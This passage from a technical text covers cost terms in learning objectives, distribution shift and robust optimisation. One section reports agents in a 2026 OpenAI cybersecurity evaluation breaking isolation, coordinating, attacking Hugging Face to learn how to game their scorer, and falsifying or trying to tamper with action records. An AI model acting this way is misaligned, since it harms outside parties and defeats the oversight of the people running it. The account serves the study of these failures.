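A bank can look for a stable model by retraining, but to find an optimal one, it would have to know how applicants would respond to models it has never used. Under some further assumptions, stable and optimal models are close to each other, so a stable one may be good enough. But the theory assumes that D(θ) is the same every time the bank deploys θ, which leaves out recessions and all other changes that the model doesn't cause. Perdomo and colleagues tested the theory on a real dataset, but they simulated people's reactions to the model.

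Some of those reactions are deliberate. Lipton notes that people can raise their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which improves their debt ratio without making them any more able to repay.

### The cost of maintenance

Retraining also costs money, because staff have to refit the model, check it and get it approved. Rahman and Tabassum included these running costs when they compared maintenance policies. They used 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018, trained a first model on those from before 2010, and tested each policy on the following nine years. Retraining cost 5 units and recalibration cost 1. They defined volatility as the sum of the average yearly changes in AUC and calibration error.

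| Policy | AUC | Calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when the data have shifted enough | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Updating only when the data had shifted enough gave about 60% of the AUC gain from yearly retraining, at roughly a quarter of the cost. The evidence for this policy is weaker than it looks in the table. Rahman and Tabassum chose its trigger levels by comparing results over the same nine years, so a lender starting in 2010 could not have known them. The uncertainty ranges for volatility also overlap heavily. The cost of 12 is hard to reconcile with the stated prices, at which one retraining and two recalibrations come to 7. The remaining 5 may be the initial training.

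The five-to-one cost ratio is also an assumption. Rahman and Tabassum chose it to reflect the greater burden of retraining, but did not measure it at a lender. They also did not assign a monetary value to the loans. Raising the AUC from 0.641 to 0.661 could save a large bank far more in avoided defaults than eight extra retrainings would cost. Volatility is also a doubtful measure of the lender's interests, since a model that ranked borrowers at random every year would have a very steady AUC.

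### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an AI agent (a model that works through a long series of actions) must exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

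The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had been given ExploitGym tasks that were impossible by mistake. They had worked out the flags by other means, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents' efforts did not improve their scores. OpenAI's models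 had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

The score counted captured flags, with no credit for stopping when a task was impossible and no penalty for harming another company. Attacking Hugging Face therefore couldn't lower the score of an agent with an impossible task. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. A few refused, but most joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

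It is less certain why they pursued the score so hard. OpenAI reports that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced it, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in July. The investigators had agreed not to study how the behaviour arose in training, and they did not check OpenAI's account. They also had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. The missing cost was not the only cause, since OpenAI found that the same kind of behaviour could become over 100 times rarer when it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT.

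### Adding a missing cost

The most direct remedy is a penalty term. The developer minimises

R(f) + λP(f)

where P measures the unwanted effect and λ is the number of units of ordinary loss that one unit of it is worth. Somebody has to choose both. If the lender scored each policy in the table above by its AUC minus λ times its cost, the triggered updates would win for any λ between about 0.0006 and 0.0027. Below that range yearly retraining would win, and above it the lender should leave the model alone.

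A penalty for misconduct also requires the developer to detect the misconduct. On an impossible task, suppose an honest agent scores 0, a successful cheat scores 1 and a cheat who is caught scores −k. If the grader catches a fraction d of the cheats, honesty scores higher on average only if k is greater than (1 − d)/d. A penalty just above 1 is enough if the grader catches half of them, but it must exceed 19 if the grader catches only 5%. The agent itself may be able to lower d. METR found falsified records of the agents' actions in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, although those it noticed were obvious small tests.

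A hard constraint replaces the price with a limit, so the developer minimises R(f) subject to P(f) ≤ b. Rahman and Tabassum, for example, looked for the lowest volatility at a cost of no more than 15. The developer no longer needs λ but has to choose b, and the limit still implies a price. A policy costing 16 would fail their test however low its volatility.

The developer must also say where the limit has to hold. Catching 60% of sepsis cases took a score threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Emory's threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan. A model can also meet a limit without serving the limit's purpose. When Wong and colleagues simulated silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, the number of alerts fell substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. A hospital could therefore meet a cap on alerts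 by silencing repeats, without making the alerts more trustworthy. Limits on an agent's actions also need enforcement. OpenAI had isolated its agents to limit what they could do, but the agents got around the isolation.

Decision-focused learning trains a model to minimise the cost of the decisions its predictions lead to. If a(f(x)) is the action that looks best given the prediction f(x), the training objective is the average of cost(a(f(x)), y). Suppose a delivery driver can choose between two roads that will take 30 and 40 minutes. Model A predicts 36 and 35 minutes, so the driver picks the slower road and loses 10 minutes. Model B predicts 10 and 20 minutes, which is much less accurate, but the driver picks the faster road. Decision-focused training would favour B, whereas training on prediction error would favour A.

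This works only if the firm describes the whole decision in advance. If a dispatcher also quotes the predicted times to customers, the time for B will be off by 20 minutes. The method is even harder to apply to sepsis alerts, because no formula gives the clinician's response. Training is also difficult because the choice of road changes only when one prediction overtakes the other, so a small adjustment to the model usually leaves the cost unchanged and gives no indication of how to improve the model. Developers therefore often train on a smoother approximation, but a model that does well on the approximation can still make poor decisions.

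When nobody can write the objective down, developers may try to learn it from human judgements. In a common version, people compare pairs of outputs, and a separate model gives each output a score r such that

P(a judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The developer then trains the main model to produce outputs with high scores. Somebody has to choose the judges and decide what they see and how to combine their views. If 60% of judges prefer A to B, A's score will be about 0.41 higher than B's, whether the other 40% mildly dislike A or would be ruined by it. The scores can also reflect only what the judges notice, so training may favour outputs that only look good.

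OpenAI's response to the July incident also puts judgement into the objective. It is making wider use of graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded, and that reward the agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses a gap in the ExploitGym score, but these graders need evidence that the agent cannot alter. The July agents already believed that a grader would examine their methods, and METR found that at least a fifth of those it studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

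### Can every cost be priced?

An economist might object that all these costs could be priced with enough effort, since every decision already implies a price. A hospital that acts on 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis has put a minimum price on a missed case, and might as well state that price explicitly.

For several of the six reasons, the objection is sound. Researchers could run a trial to see whether sepsis alerts save lives, and they could time how long nurses spend on false ones. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. That link is a starting point for estimating the cost of a missed case, though it doesn't prove that the delay caused the deaths. Rough estimates can be enough, as in the earlier clinic example, where a wide range of costs led to the same choice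 of model.

Disagreement about values is harder to resolve this way. Even if a survey established how much weight patients, nurses and hospital managers give to a false alarm, someone would still have to decide whose weight belongs in the objective. Averaging them is one option, and it needs a justification like any other.

Performative effects are hard to write down for a different reason, which is that the data needed to estimate them may not exist before deployment. In the bank example, the default rates in the old records are 70% and 30% whether or not the model's predictions will influence applicants. The bank could find out whether they will only by using a model or experimenting with interest rates, and applicants would bear part of the cost.

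The objection is weakest for costs that nobody has thought of, a problem Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness. OpenAI can now penalise break-ins at other companies, but it warns that future incidents may not resemble this one. A general penalty for "any serious harm" would require a person or a model to recognise the harm in each new case, and training would favour whatever that judge missed.

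## Kinds of distribution shift and what can be inferred about them

Even when the objective includes every cost, the model that does best on old cases may not do best on new ones. How much its performance changes, and whether anyone can detect the change before the true labels are available, depends on which part of the distribution has changed.

### Five kinds of shift

A case has inputs X, such as a patient's age and blood tests, and an answer Y, such as whether the patient is ill. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

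P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses this split to define three kinds of shift. In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. For example, a clinic starts to see older patients, but patients with the same findings are as likely to be ill as before. In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not, as when an illness becomes rarer but the people who have it show the same symptoms. In concept shift, or concept drift, P(X) stays the same but P(Y | X) changes, so the same findings carry a different risk, as they would have if asthmatic pneumonia patients had been sent home.

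Several parts of the distribution often change at once. Label shift also changes P(Y | X), since a positive test is weaker evidence of illness when the illness is rarer, but Bayes' rule determines the size of that change. Any of these shifts can have an outside cause or result from using the model.

A population is also a mixture of groups:

P(X, Y) = Σ P(g) P(X, Y | g)

If only the group proportions P(g) change and the inputs record each patient's group, the result is covariate shift. If the inputs don't record the group, the result can look like concept shift. Suppose that among patients with identical records, 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers are ill, but the records don't show who smokes. If a third of these patients smoke, 10% of them are ill. If two-thirds smoke, 15% are ill, even though the rates for smokers and non-smokers haven't changed.

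Finally, some inputs may never have occurred in training, such as the children whom the pneumonia study excluded. The old data contain no P(Y | X) for them to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift fails when the old and new inputs cover different ranges. Its replacement definition uses optimal transport, which pairs cases from one distribution with nearby cases from the other.

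### Noise and manipulation

Two samples from the same distribution also differ. If 10% of a clinic's patients are ill, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain between 81 and 119 ill patients, so a month with 90 is not evidence of a shift. A monitor that tests each of the pneumonia study's 46 findings separately at the 5% level would raise 2.3 alarms on average even if nothing had changed. Outcomes also vary randomly when P(Y | X) is fixed, so among patients with the same findings and a 10% risk, some fall ill and most do not.

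Manipulation can take the form of any of the shifts above, but somebody chooses the change with the model in mind and can choose another after the developer responds. It can also be harder to detect. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeats an earlier set of experiments on detecting shifts in images. Some of the images had been rotated, moved or zoomed, while others had small pixel changes calculated to increase a model's loss. The calculated changes were the hardest to detect when only a small share of the images had them. A statistical alarm doesn't show whether a shift was deliberate, so a bank that suspects fraud would have to look at who sent the unusual applications.

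### When illness becomes rarer

In the clinic example, 100 of 1,000 patients were ill, a missed case cost 20 and a false alarm cost 1. Model A missed 40% of the ill patients and gave false alarms for 2.2% of the healthy ones (20 of 900). Model B missed 10% and gave false alarms for 16.7% (150 of 900). If the illness rate changes to π and these error rates stay the same, the costs per 1,000 patients are

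A: 1,000 × [20 × 0.4π + 0.0222(1 − π)] = 8,000π + 22.2(1 − π)

B: 1,000 × [20 × 0.1π + 0.1667(1 − π)] = 2,000π + 166.7(1 − π)

At 10% illness, A costs 820 and B costs 350, as before. At 1%, A costs 80 + 22 = 102 and B costs 20 + 165 = 185, so A is now the better model. The costs are equal when 6,000π = 144.4(1 − π), which gives an illness rate of about 2.4%. The models and the cost of each error are the same at both rates, but at 1% there are far fewer ill patients for B to catch and slightly more healthy patients for it to flag wrongly.

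If A and B are the same calibrated model with different thresholds, the clinic can work out the new threshold. The odds of illness have fallen from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11, and under label shift every patient's odds fall by that factor. It is still worth treating anyone whose true risk is above 4.8%, or odds of 1:20. But the model was calibrated when illness was more common, so that risk now corresponds to a score of about 35%, or odds of 11:20.

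The clinic might estimate the new illness rate without diagnosing anyone. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) explains that if P(X | Y) is fixed, a change in P(X) can only come from a change in P(Y). Model A flags 60% of ill patients and 2.2% of healthy ones, so it should flag 80 patients per thousand at 10% illness and 28 at 1%. If it flags 28, the clinic can solve for the illness rate π and get 1%. With only 1,000 patients, however, the sampling error is about 1.8 percentage points either way, which is too large to choose between A and B. With 10,000 patients, it is about 0.6 points.

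More patients don't help if the assumption is wrong. The number of flags could also drop because a blood analyser has started to read low. The illness rate would then still be 10%, and a clinic that switched to A would miss many more ill patients than it expected.

### Reweighting old cases

Covariate shift allows a different correction. Write p(x) for the density of inputs in training and q(x) for their density in use. If P(Y | X) is the same in both, the risk in use is

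R_use(f) = ∫ E[ℓ(f(x), Y) | x] q(x) dx

Multiplying and dividing by p(x) turns this into an average over the training distribution:

R_use(f) = ∫ E[ℓ(f(x), Y) | x] (q(x)/p(x)) p(x) dx = E_train[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)], with w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

A developer can therefore estimate the loss in use from old labelled cases by giving each one the weight w(x). This method, called importance weighting, needs inputs from deployment but not their labels. Since nobody knows the two densities exactly, developers often train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and calculate the weights from its probabilities.

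The weights can also go into the training objective. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out when they should. If the model family can't represent the true relation, weighting by q/p is optimal in large samples. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve fits best where most of the training cases are, and the weights move that region to where most of the new cases will be. Unweighted training is optimal if the family can represent the true relation.

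Weighting has a price in precision. Suppose a group makes up 5% of 1,000 training cases but 50% of the cases in use. Each of its 50 members gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10, and each of the other 950 cases gets 0.5/0.95 = 0.526. If the loss varies equally in both groups, the weighted average is as precise as an unweighted average over

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (50 × 10² + 950 × 0.526²) ≈ 190 cases

The confidence interval is about 2.3 times as wide as it would be with 1,000 cases. If the group were 0.5% of the training data, the effective sample size would be about 20. If the training data contained nobody from the group, the method would fail because there would be no cases to weight.

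Developers often cap the weights to keep a few cases from dominating the estimate. With a cap of 5, the sample in the first example has an effective size of about 370 cases, which makes the estimate more precise. But the group then counts as a third of the population instead of half, so the estimate is for the wrong mixture of patients.

### A bound on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on a model's error in new conditions without assuming that P(Y | X) stays the same. It concerns yes-or-no predictions. Let S be the source of the training data, T the target conditions in which people will use the model, and H the family of models that the learner can choose from. Then for every model h in H,

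ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

ε_T(h) is the model's error rate in use, which the developer wants to know, and ε_S(h) is its error rate on the source, which a held-out test estimates.

The term ½ d(S, T) measures how much the source and target input distributions differ, relative to the models in H. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree on source cases and how often they disagree on target cases. A change in the inputs that doesn't affect how often any pair disagrees adds nothing to this term. The developer can estimate it from unlabelled cases by training a classifier to tell source from target, though finding the best classifier is usually computationally intractable.

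λ is the smallest total error that a single model in H can have on the two domains together. If h* is that model, λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*). A small λ means that some model works well in both places.

The proof compares h with h*. If h is wrong about a target case, either h* is also wrong or the two models disagree. So h's target error is at most h*'s target error plus the rate at which the models disagree on target cases. That rate is at most ½ d higher than their disagreement rate on source cases. They can disagree on a source case only if one of them is wrong, so their source disagreement rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

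Suppose a model errs on 10% of source cases, the rate at which any two models disagree differs by at most 8 percentage points between the domains, and λ is 4%. The model's error in use is then at most 22%. Estimating the distance from samples adds a term for chance, which makes the guarantee much weaker. For a linear rule on 46 inputs, with 10,000 unlabelled cases from each domain and 95% confidence, that term alone is 122 percentage points, so the bound exceeds 100% and gives no information. With a million cases from each domain, the term is still about 15 points. The bound is therefore more useful for showing what a model's performance in use depends on than for certifying a particular model.

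### What unlabelled cases cannot reveal

The developer also can't calculate λ without labels from the target. Patients at two hospitals could have the same distribution of findings, but with the findings that indicate illness at one hospital indicating health at the other. A model could then be right about every patient at the first hospital and wrong about every patient at the second. The distance d would be zero, but λ would be 100%, because any findings that a model classifies correctly at one hospital are classified incorrectly at the other.

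The second hospital's unlabelled records would look the same as if nothing had changed, so a calculation that uses only those records must give the same result in both situations. Smaller changes in P(Y | X) are also undetectable from unlabelled records if the distribution of inputs stays the same. A method for detecting such changes without new labels must rely on something else, such as an assumption about which parts of the distribution can change.

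Newer monitors have the same limit. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents one for models that take a table of labelled examples along with the new cases and predict the answers in one step. The monitor briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new cases while staying correct on some old labelled ones. These aims conflict when the new cases resemble the old, but the model can more easily achieve both when the new cases are very different. The monitor therefore raises an alarm when the model's loss on the old cases is unusually low. On 14 datasets, it matched or outperformed 15 other detectors on harmful shifts and was less prone to false alarms about harmless ones.

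Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the new inputs have the same distribution as the old, the chance of an alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the chosen alarm rate and K is the number of calibration runs. With α at 5% and 99 runs, the limit is 6%. But the monitor is not given the new answers, so the same limit applies when P(Y | X) has changed completely and the input distribution has not, which means the monitor will usually miss such a change. The guarantee also does not cover the main benchmark results, for which the researchers chose a learning rate using examples of known shifts.

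A direct check needs some new labels, though not always many. If a model errs on 20% of new cases, labelling 250 of them at random is enough to estimate that rate to within about 5 percentage points. The difficulty is often waiting for the labels, since a lender may not know for years whether a loan will be repaid.

### Which shifts occur in practice

Once answers are available, researchers can ask how much of a change in performance came from the inputs and how much from the relation between inputs and answers. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a standard formula. Write Z₀(x) and Z₁(x) for the model's average loss on cases with inputs x under the old and new relations, and E₀ and E₁ for averages over the old and new inputs. The change in average loss is then

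(E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

where the bracketed part is due to covariate shift and the rest to the changed relation.

The split depends partly on convention. Suppose a model errs on 5% of young people and 15% of old people, and 80% of the training cases are young. Its error rate is 7%. In use, only 20% of cases are young and the error rate for old people has risen to 25%, so the overall rate is 21%. The formula changes the age mix first and attributes 8 of the 14 extra points to the changed relation. If it changed the relation first, it would attribute only 2. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) proposes a compromise that compares the two relations on inputs common in both populations, which gives 5 points in this example.

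Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this last method to census and traffic data, mostly comparing one state or city with another. In 87.2% of the pairs of places where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, the changed relation accounted for over half of the fall (the paper's introduction gives 80%). A model trained in California to predict income lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, and 89% of that loss came from the changed relation. In a comparison across time instead of place, a model of public health-insurance coverage lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, but only 13% of that loss came from the changed relation.

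The kind of shift also affected how well old test scores predicted new ones. Across many models, accuracy in California explained only 19% of the variation in accuracy in Puerto Rico, while accuracy in 2010 explained 75% of the variation in accuracy in 2017. So a developer who picks the model with the best held-out score has less reason to trust that choice if the relation may change.

Liu and colleagues suspect that tables of data are prone to changed relations because they leave out relevant facts, as in the smoking example. A photograph, by contrast, usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives the same explanation and studies 7,650 shifts between places. These all come from three of the census datasets that Liu and colleagues had used, so they add no evidence about hospitals or banks.

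Evidence from companies is weaker. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines eight business prediction tasks and classifies the four where accuracy rose by more than 7 percentage points as covariate and concept shift together, and the other four as mainly covariate shift. But a larger share of easy cases could raise accuracy that much without any change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) describes a procedure for credit models that tests for a changed mix of customers, then for covariate shift, and attributes any remaining deterioration to a decline in the model itself. Recording errors could also account for some of that remainder.

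Experiments in social science suggest that the invisible part can sometimes be estimated. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies in which 65 sites repeated experiments on 25 hypotheses. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits was not enough to predict one site's results reliably from another's. But on a standardised scale, the remaining shift was often smaller than the visible shift in those traits. Prediction intervals based on this pattern were reliable and much shorter than worst-case intervals. However, the sites were all trying to run the same experiment, so their differences came from many small accidents. The researchers warn that the pattern may fail if, for instance, one site recruits students and another only middle-aged people. Relying on it would be even riskier when someone is manipulating the data.

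### Reproducing a shift on labelled data

Recorded inputs can change even when the population has not. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the software failed to match users to their listening history and filled in zeros, in which case their risk is unchanged.

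The researchers simulated both problems and tried to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that were correct with the share of departures it caught. Importance weighting treats the fall as a change in the population, while optimal transport, as they used it, treats the fall as a change in the records and gives each new case the label of the old cases it is paired with. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

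| What happened | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was true and did worse than assuming no change when that assumption was false. When both problems occurred, neither method helped.

Leest and colleagues recreate the observed changes on old cases whose answers are known. For example, the developer can learn from the software's logs that matching failed for 30% of users. The developer then blanks the same fields for a random 30% of the old cases, reweights those cases using inputs that the fault did not affect, and scores the model on the result. Repeating the test without the fault shows how much a repair would gain.

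They tested this on 12 datasets from a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which contain real differences between populations, and added simulated faults. With missing values, the average error of the estimated F1 score was 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. The method was usually the most accurate on other data too, though assuming no change was more accurate for F1 on loan defaults with missing values.

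The method also helped decide which faults to fix. In a 12-week simulation of the streaming service, one week's matching failure affected many users but was hardly worth repairing, while correcting a payment code would have helped more. Three weeks later, the method correctly identified an error in currency units as the most valuable repair. Without the reweighting, it would have estimated that fixing the error would make the model slightly worse.

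These results are for favourable conditions, because the researchers created the faults themselves and mostly assumed that the developer had identified them correctly. Reweighting also can't reproduce a change in how people with the same inputs behave. In week 8 of the simulation, the model's performance dropped sharply as the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled, and the method missed the drop. The drop occurred even without the simulated faults, and its cause is unknown. The correct answers took 37 days to arrive, so a real service would have relied on the mistaken estimate for more than a month.

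## Robustness as the worst case over a set of distributions

Correcting for a shift requires knowing which shift has happened, which is impossible before deployment. But a developer may have some idea of what could change and by how much. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) builds that idea into the objective. The developer specifies a set of distributions that might occur in deployment, then chooses the model with the smallest worst-case loss, meaning its highest average loss on any distribution in the set.

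### The objective

In symbols, the learning procedure looks for

min over f in F of [ max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] ]

F is the family of models to choose from, and U is the uncertainty set. Q is a distribution in U, and E_Q is the average over cases (X, Y) drawn from Q. For each model f, the inner maximum is its highest average loss on any distribution in U, and the distribution that produces it can differ between models. The outer minimum selects the model with the lowest worst-case loss. If U contains only the training distribution, the objective is ordinary risk.

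Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, relate worst-case robustness to maxmin expected utility, a 1989 theory by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler. In that theory, a person who can't settle on one probability distribution ranks options by their lowest expected utility over all the distributions under consideration.

DRO guarantees that if U contains the distribution of the data in use, the average loss in use can't exceed the worst-case average loss over U. Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (2026) note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* that the set has to be large enough to include the true distribution, but that including distributions that could not realistically occur makes the solution needlessly cautious.

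### Four kinds of uncertainty set

Many sets contain every distribution within some distance ε, the radius, of the training distribution. One kind of distance, the f-divergence, measures how far the weights on the recorded cases have changed. If case i has weight pᵢ in the data and qᵢ in the alternative distribution, the set is

Σ pᵢ φ(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ ε

where φ is a convex function that equals 0 when a weight is unchanged. With φ(t) = (t − 1)²/2, doubling the weight of a tenth of the cases, and shrinking the other weights to compensate, takes a radius of about 0.056.

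Such a set protects against a different mix of the recorded cases. Because the weights apply to inputs and answers together, it also covers some changes in P(Y | X), such as more deaths among patients with the same findings. But a case that is absent from the data has zero weight, and reweighting cannot add it. The pneumonia records contain no children, for example, so no reweighting of them can include children. Wen, Fan and Yang (2026) criticise f-divergence sets for this reason in *3D-Learning*.

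Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fixed fraction of cases, such as the worst fifth. It is also the highest average loss that reweighting the cases can produce when each weight is capped. If no case can count for more than five times its original weight, the average is highest when the worst fifth of cases count five times and the rest count for nothing.

Suppose two models have these losses:

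| | Loss for 90% of people | Loss for the other 10% | Average | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.150 | 0.350 |
| Model Q | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.187 | 0.215 |

Half of the worst fifth comes from the 10% group and half from everyone else, so the average loss on it is (0.60 + 0.10)/2 = 0.35 for P and (0.25 + 0.18)/2 = 0.215 for Q. These are also the average losses P and Q would have if the smaller group's share rose to 50%. Q is therefore better on the worst fifth, even though P has the lower average loss overall. If the smaller group's share changes to s, P's average loss is 0.10 + 0.50s and Q's is 0.18 + 0.07s, so Q is better once s passes about 19%.

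The worst-fifth figure is also an upper bound on the average loss of every group that makes up at least a fifth of the population, and nobody has to name the groups in advance. Smaller groups can have a higher average loss. Under model Q, for example, 10% of the population has a loss of 0.25, which is above the model's worst-fifth figure of 0.215.

CVaR needs a graded loss. If each prediction scores 0 or 1, a model that errs on 8% of cases has all its errors in the worst fifth, where its error rate is 40%. A model that errs on 6% has an error rate of 30% there, so the two models rank the same as they do on plain accuracy. With a graded loss such as log loss, the worst cases may include people whose recorded answer is wrong, and the objective then rewards the model for fitting those wrong answers.

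Wasserstein sets allow the cases themselves to change. The Wasserstein distance is the earth mover's distance from the discussion of performative prediction, here with a cost c(x, z) for moving a unit of probability from z to x. A set of radius ρ can therefore contain distributions that include patients slightly older than any in the records. Someone has to define the cost, including whether a one-year change in age counts as much as a change of one heartbeat per minute.

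The set contains infinitely many distributions, but Kharitenko and colleagues restate a known result that makes the search manageable:

worst average loss = min over μ ≥ 0 of { μρ + average over training cases z of max over x [ℓ(x) − μc(x, z)] }

Here x and z each stand for a whole case, and μ controls how heavily movement is penalized. Each training case moves to the point where its loss minus the movement penalty is highest. If the loss is convex, standard software can often solve the resulting problem. Neural networks usually need approximations, and Wen and colleagues warn that these can make training too cautious.

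Small adversarial changes to inputs, such as the calculated pixel changes mentioned earlier, fit in here. A common defence, adversarial training, minimises

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ(f(X + δ), Y) ]

so every input may move by up to ρ while its answer stays the same. This is a Wasserstein set with a limit on each individual movement instead of the average. An average limit of 0.1 would let 1% of cases move by 10 units each, but an individual limit of 0.1 would not. Neither set suits every change that people consider minor. Rotating a photograph alters most of its pixels, so a set large enough to include the rotation would also include many images that nobody would ever take.

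The last kind of set uses named groups. It contains every mixture of m groups, in any proportions:

Q = Σ q_g P_g, where the proportions q_g add up to 1

The average loss on a mixture of groups can't exceed the loss on its worst group, so the inner maximum is the largest group loss. Minimizing it protects against any change in the groups' proportions, but not against changes within a group or the growth of a group that nobody identified.

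The way the groups are defined matters as much as the choice of feature. In the pneumonia study, splitting patients by asthma alone would not have helped. The asthmatic patients in the records rarely died, so a model that rated them low-risk would have done well on both groups. Splitting by both asthma and outcome produces four groups, including asthmatic patients who died. Increasing that group's share relative to asthmatic patients who survived can represent the higher death rate that sending asthmatic patients home might have caused. But someone would first have had to suspect that asthma mattered, and the patients who died in hospital would have had to resemble those who would die at home.

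### Costs and shift in one objective

In the clinic example, the loss is the deployment cost and U is a range of illness rates. The error rates of models A and B and the cost of each error are the same as before.

| Illness rate | Cost of A per 1,000 patients | Cost of B per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 62 | 176 |
| 1% | 102 | 185 |
| 2% | 182 | 203 |
| 20% | 1,618 | 533 |

If the clinic expects an illness rate between 1% and 20%, the worst-case cost is 1,618 for A and 533 for B, so it should choose B. If it expects a rate between 0.5% and 2%, the worst-case costs are 182 and 203, so it should choose A. Both models cost more as the illness rate rises, so only the top of the range affects the choice. The clinic should choose B whenever the top is above the break-even rate of about 2.4%.

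A clinic that accounted for the shift but ignored the costs would make the wrong choice. Over the range from 1% to 20%, A's error rate never exceeds 9.8%, while B's reaches 16.6%. A clinic that minimised its worst error rate would therefore choose A, at up to three times the cost of B. The worst conditions for B also depend on whether the clinic measures errors or costs. B's error rate is highest when illness is rare, because it raises so many false alarms, but its cost is highest when illness is common.

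The general form is decision-focused learning with a worst case added:

min over f in F of [ max over Q in U of E_Q[cost(a(f(X)), Y)] ]

where a(f(X)) is the action that somebody takes on the prediction. Wen and colleagues apply it to a company that must reserve computing power before it knows how many requests its language model will receive. Reserving too little can severely degrade the service, while reserving too much just wastes money. To find difficult but believable demand, they use a diffusion model, a type of model that generates new examples resembling its training data. Their set contains the distributions that such a model can produce while still fitting the real data to within ε, so it can include cases nobody has recorded. They report that in simulations this beat older DRO methods both on average and in the worst case, though on only one kind of task.

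The clinic cannot determine from this mathematics alone whether illness could reach 20%. It also needs knowledge of the disease, the season and the people who are likely to come. Specifying U is therefore a judgement about deployment, and so is using the training distribution alone, which assumes that the distribution will not change.

### The group DRO experiments

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the group version practical for large neural networks. Their algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and repeats three steps:

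1. Take a training example from some group g and compute the model's loss on it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to q_g.

Groups with high losses gain weight, so the model learns more from them. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0. With η = 0.1, one update for each group changes the weights to 48% and 52%. After ten updates each with the same losses, the weights would be 31% and 69%. In practice, the second group's loss falls as the model improves on it, which slows the change. An earlier algorithm put all the emphasis on the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found could be unstable. They prove that the error of the gradual version shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, but only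 for convex losses, so the proof does not cover neural networks.

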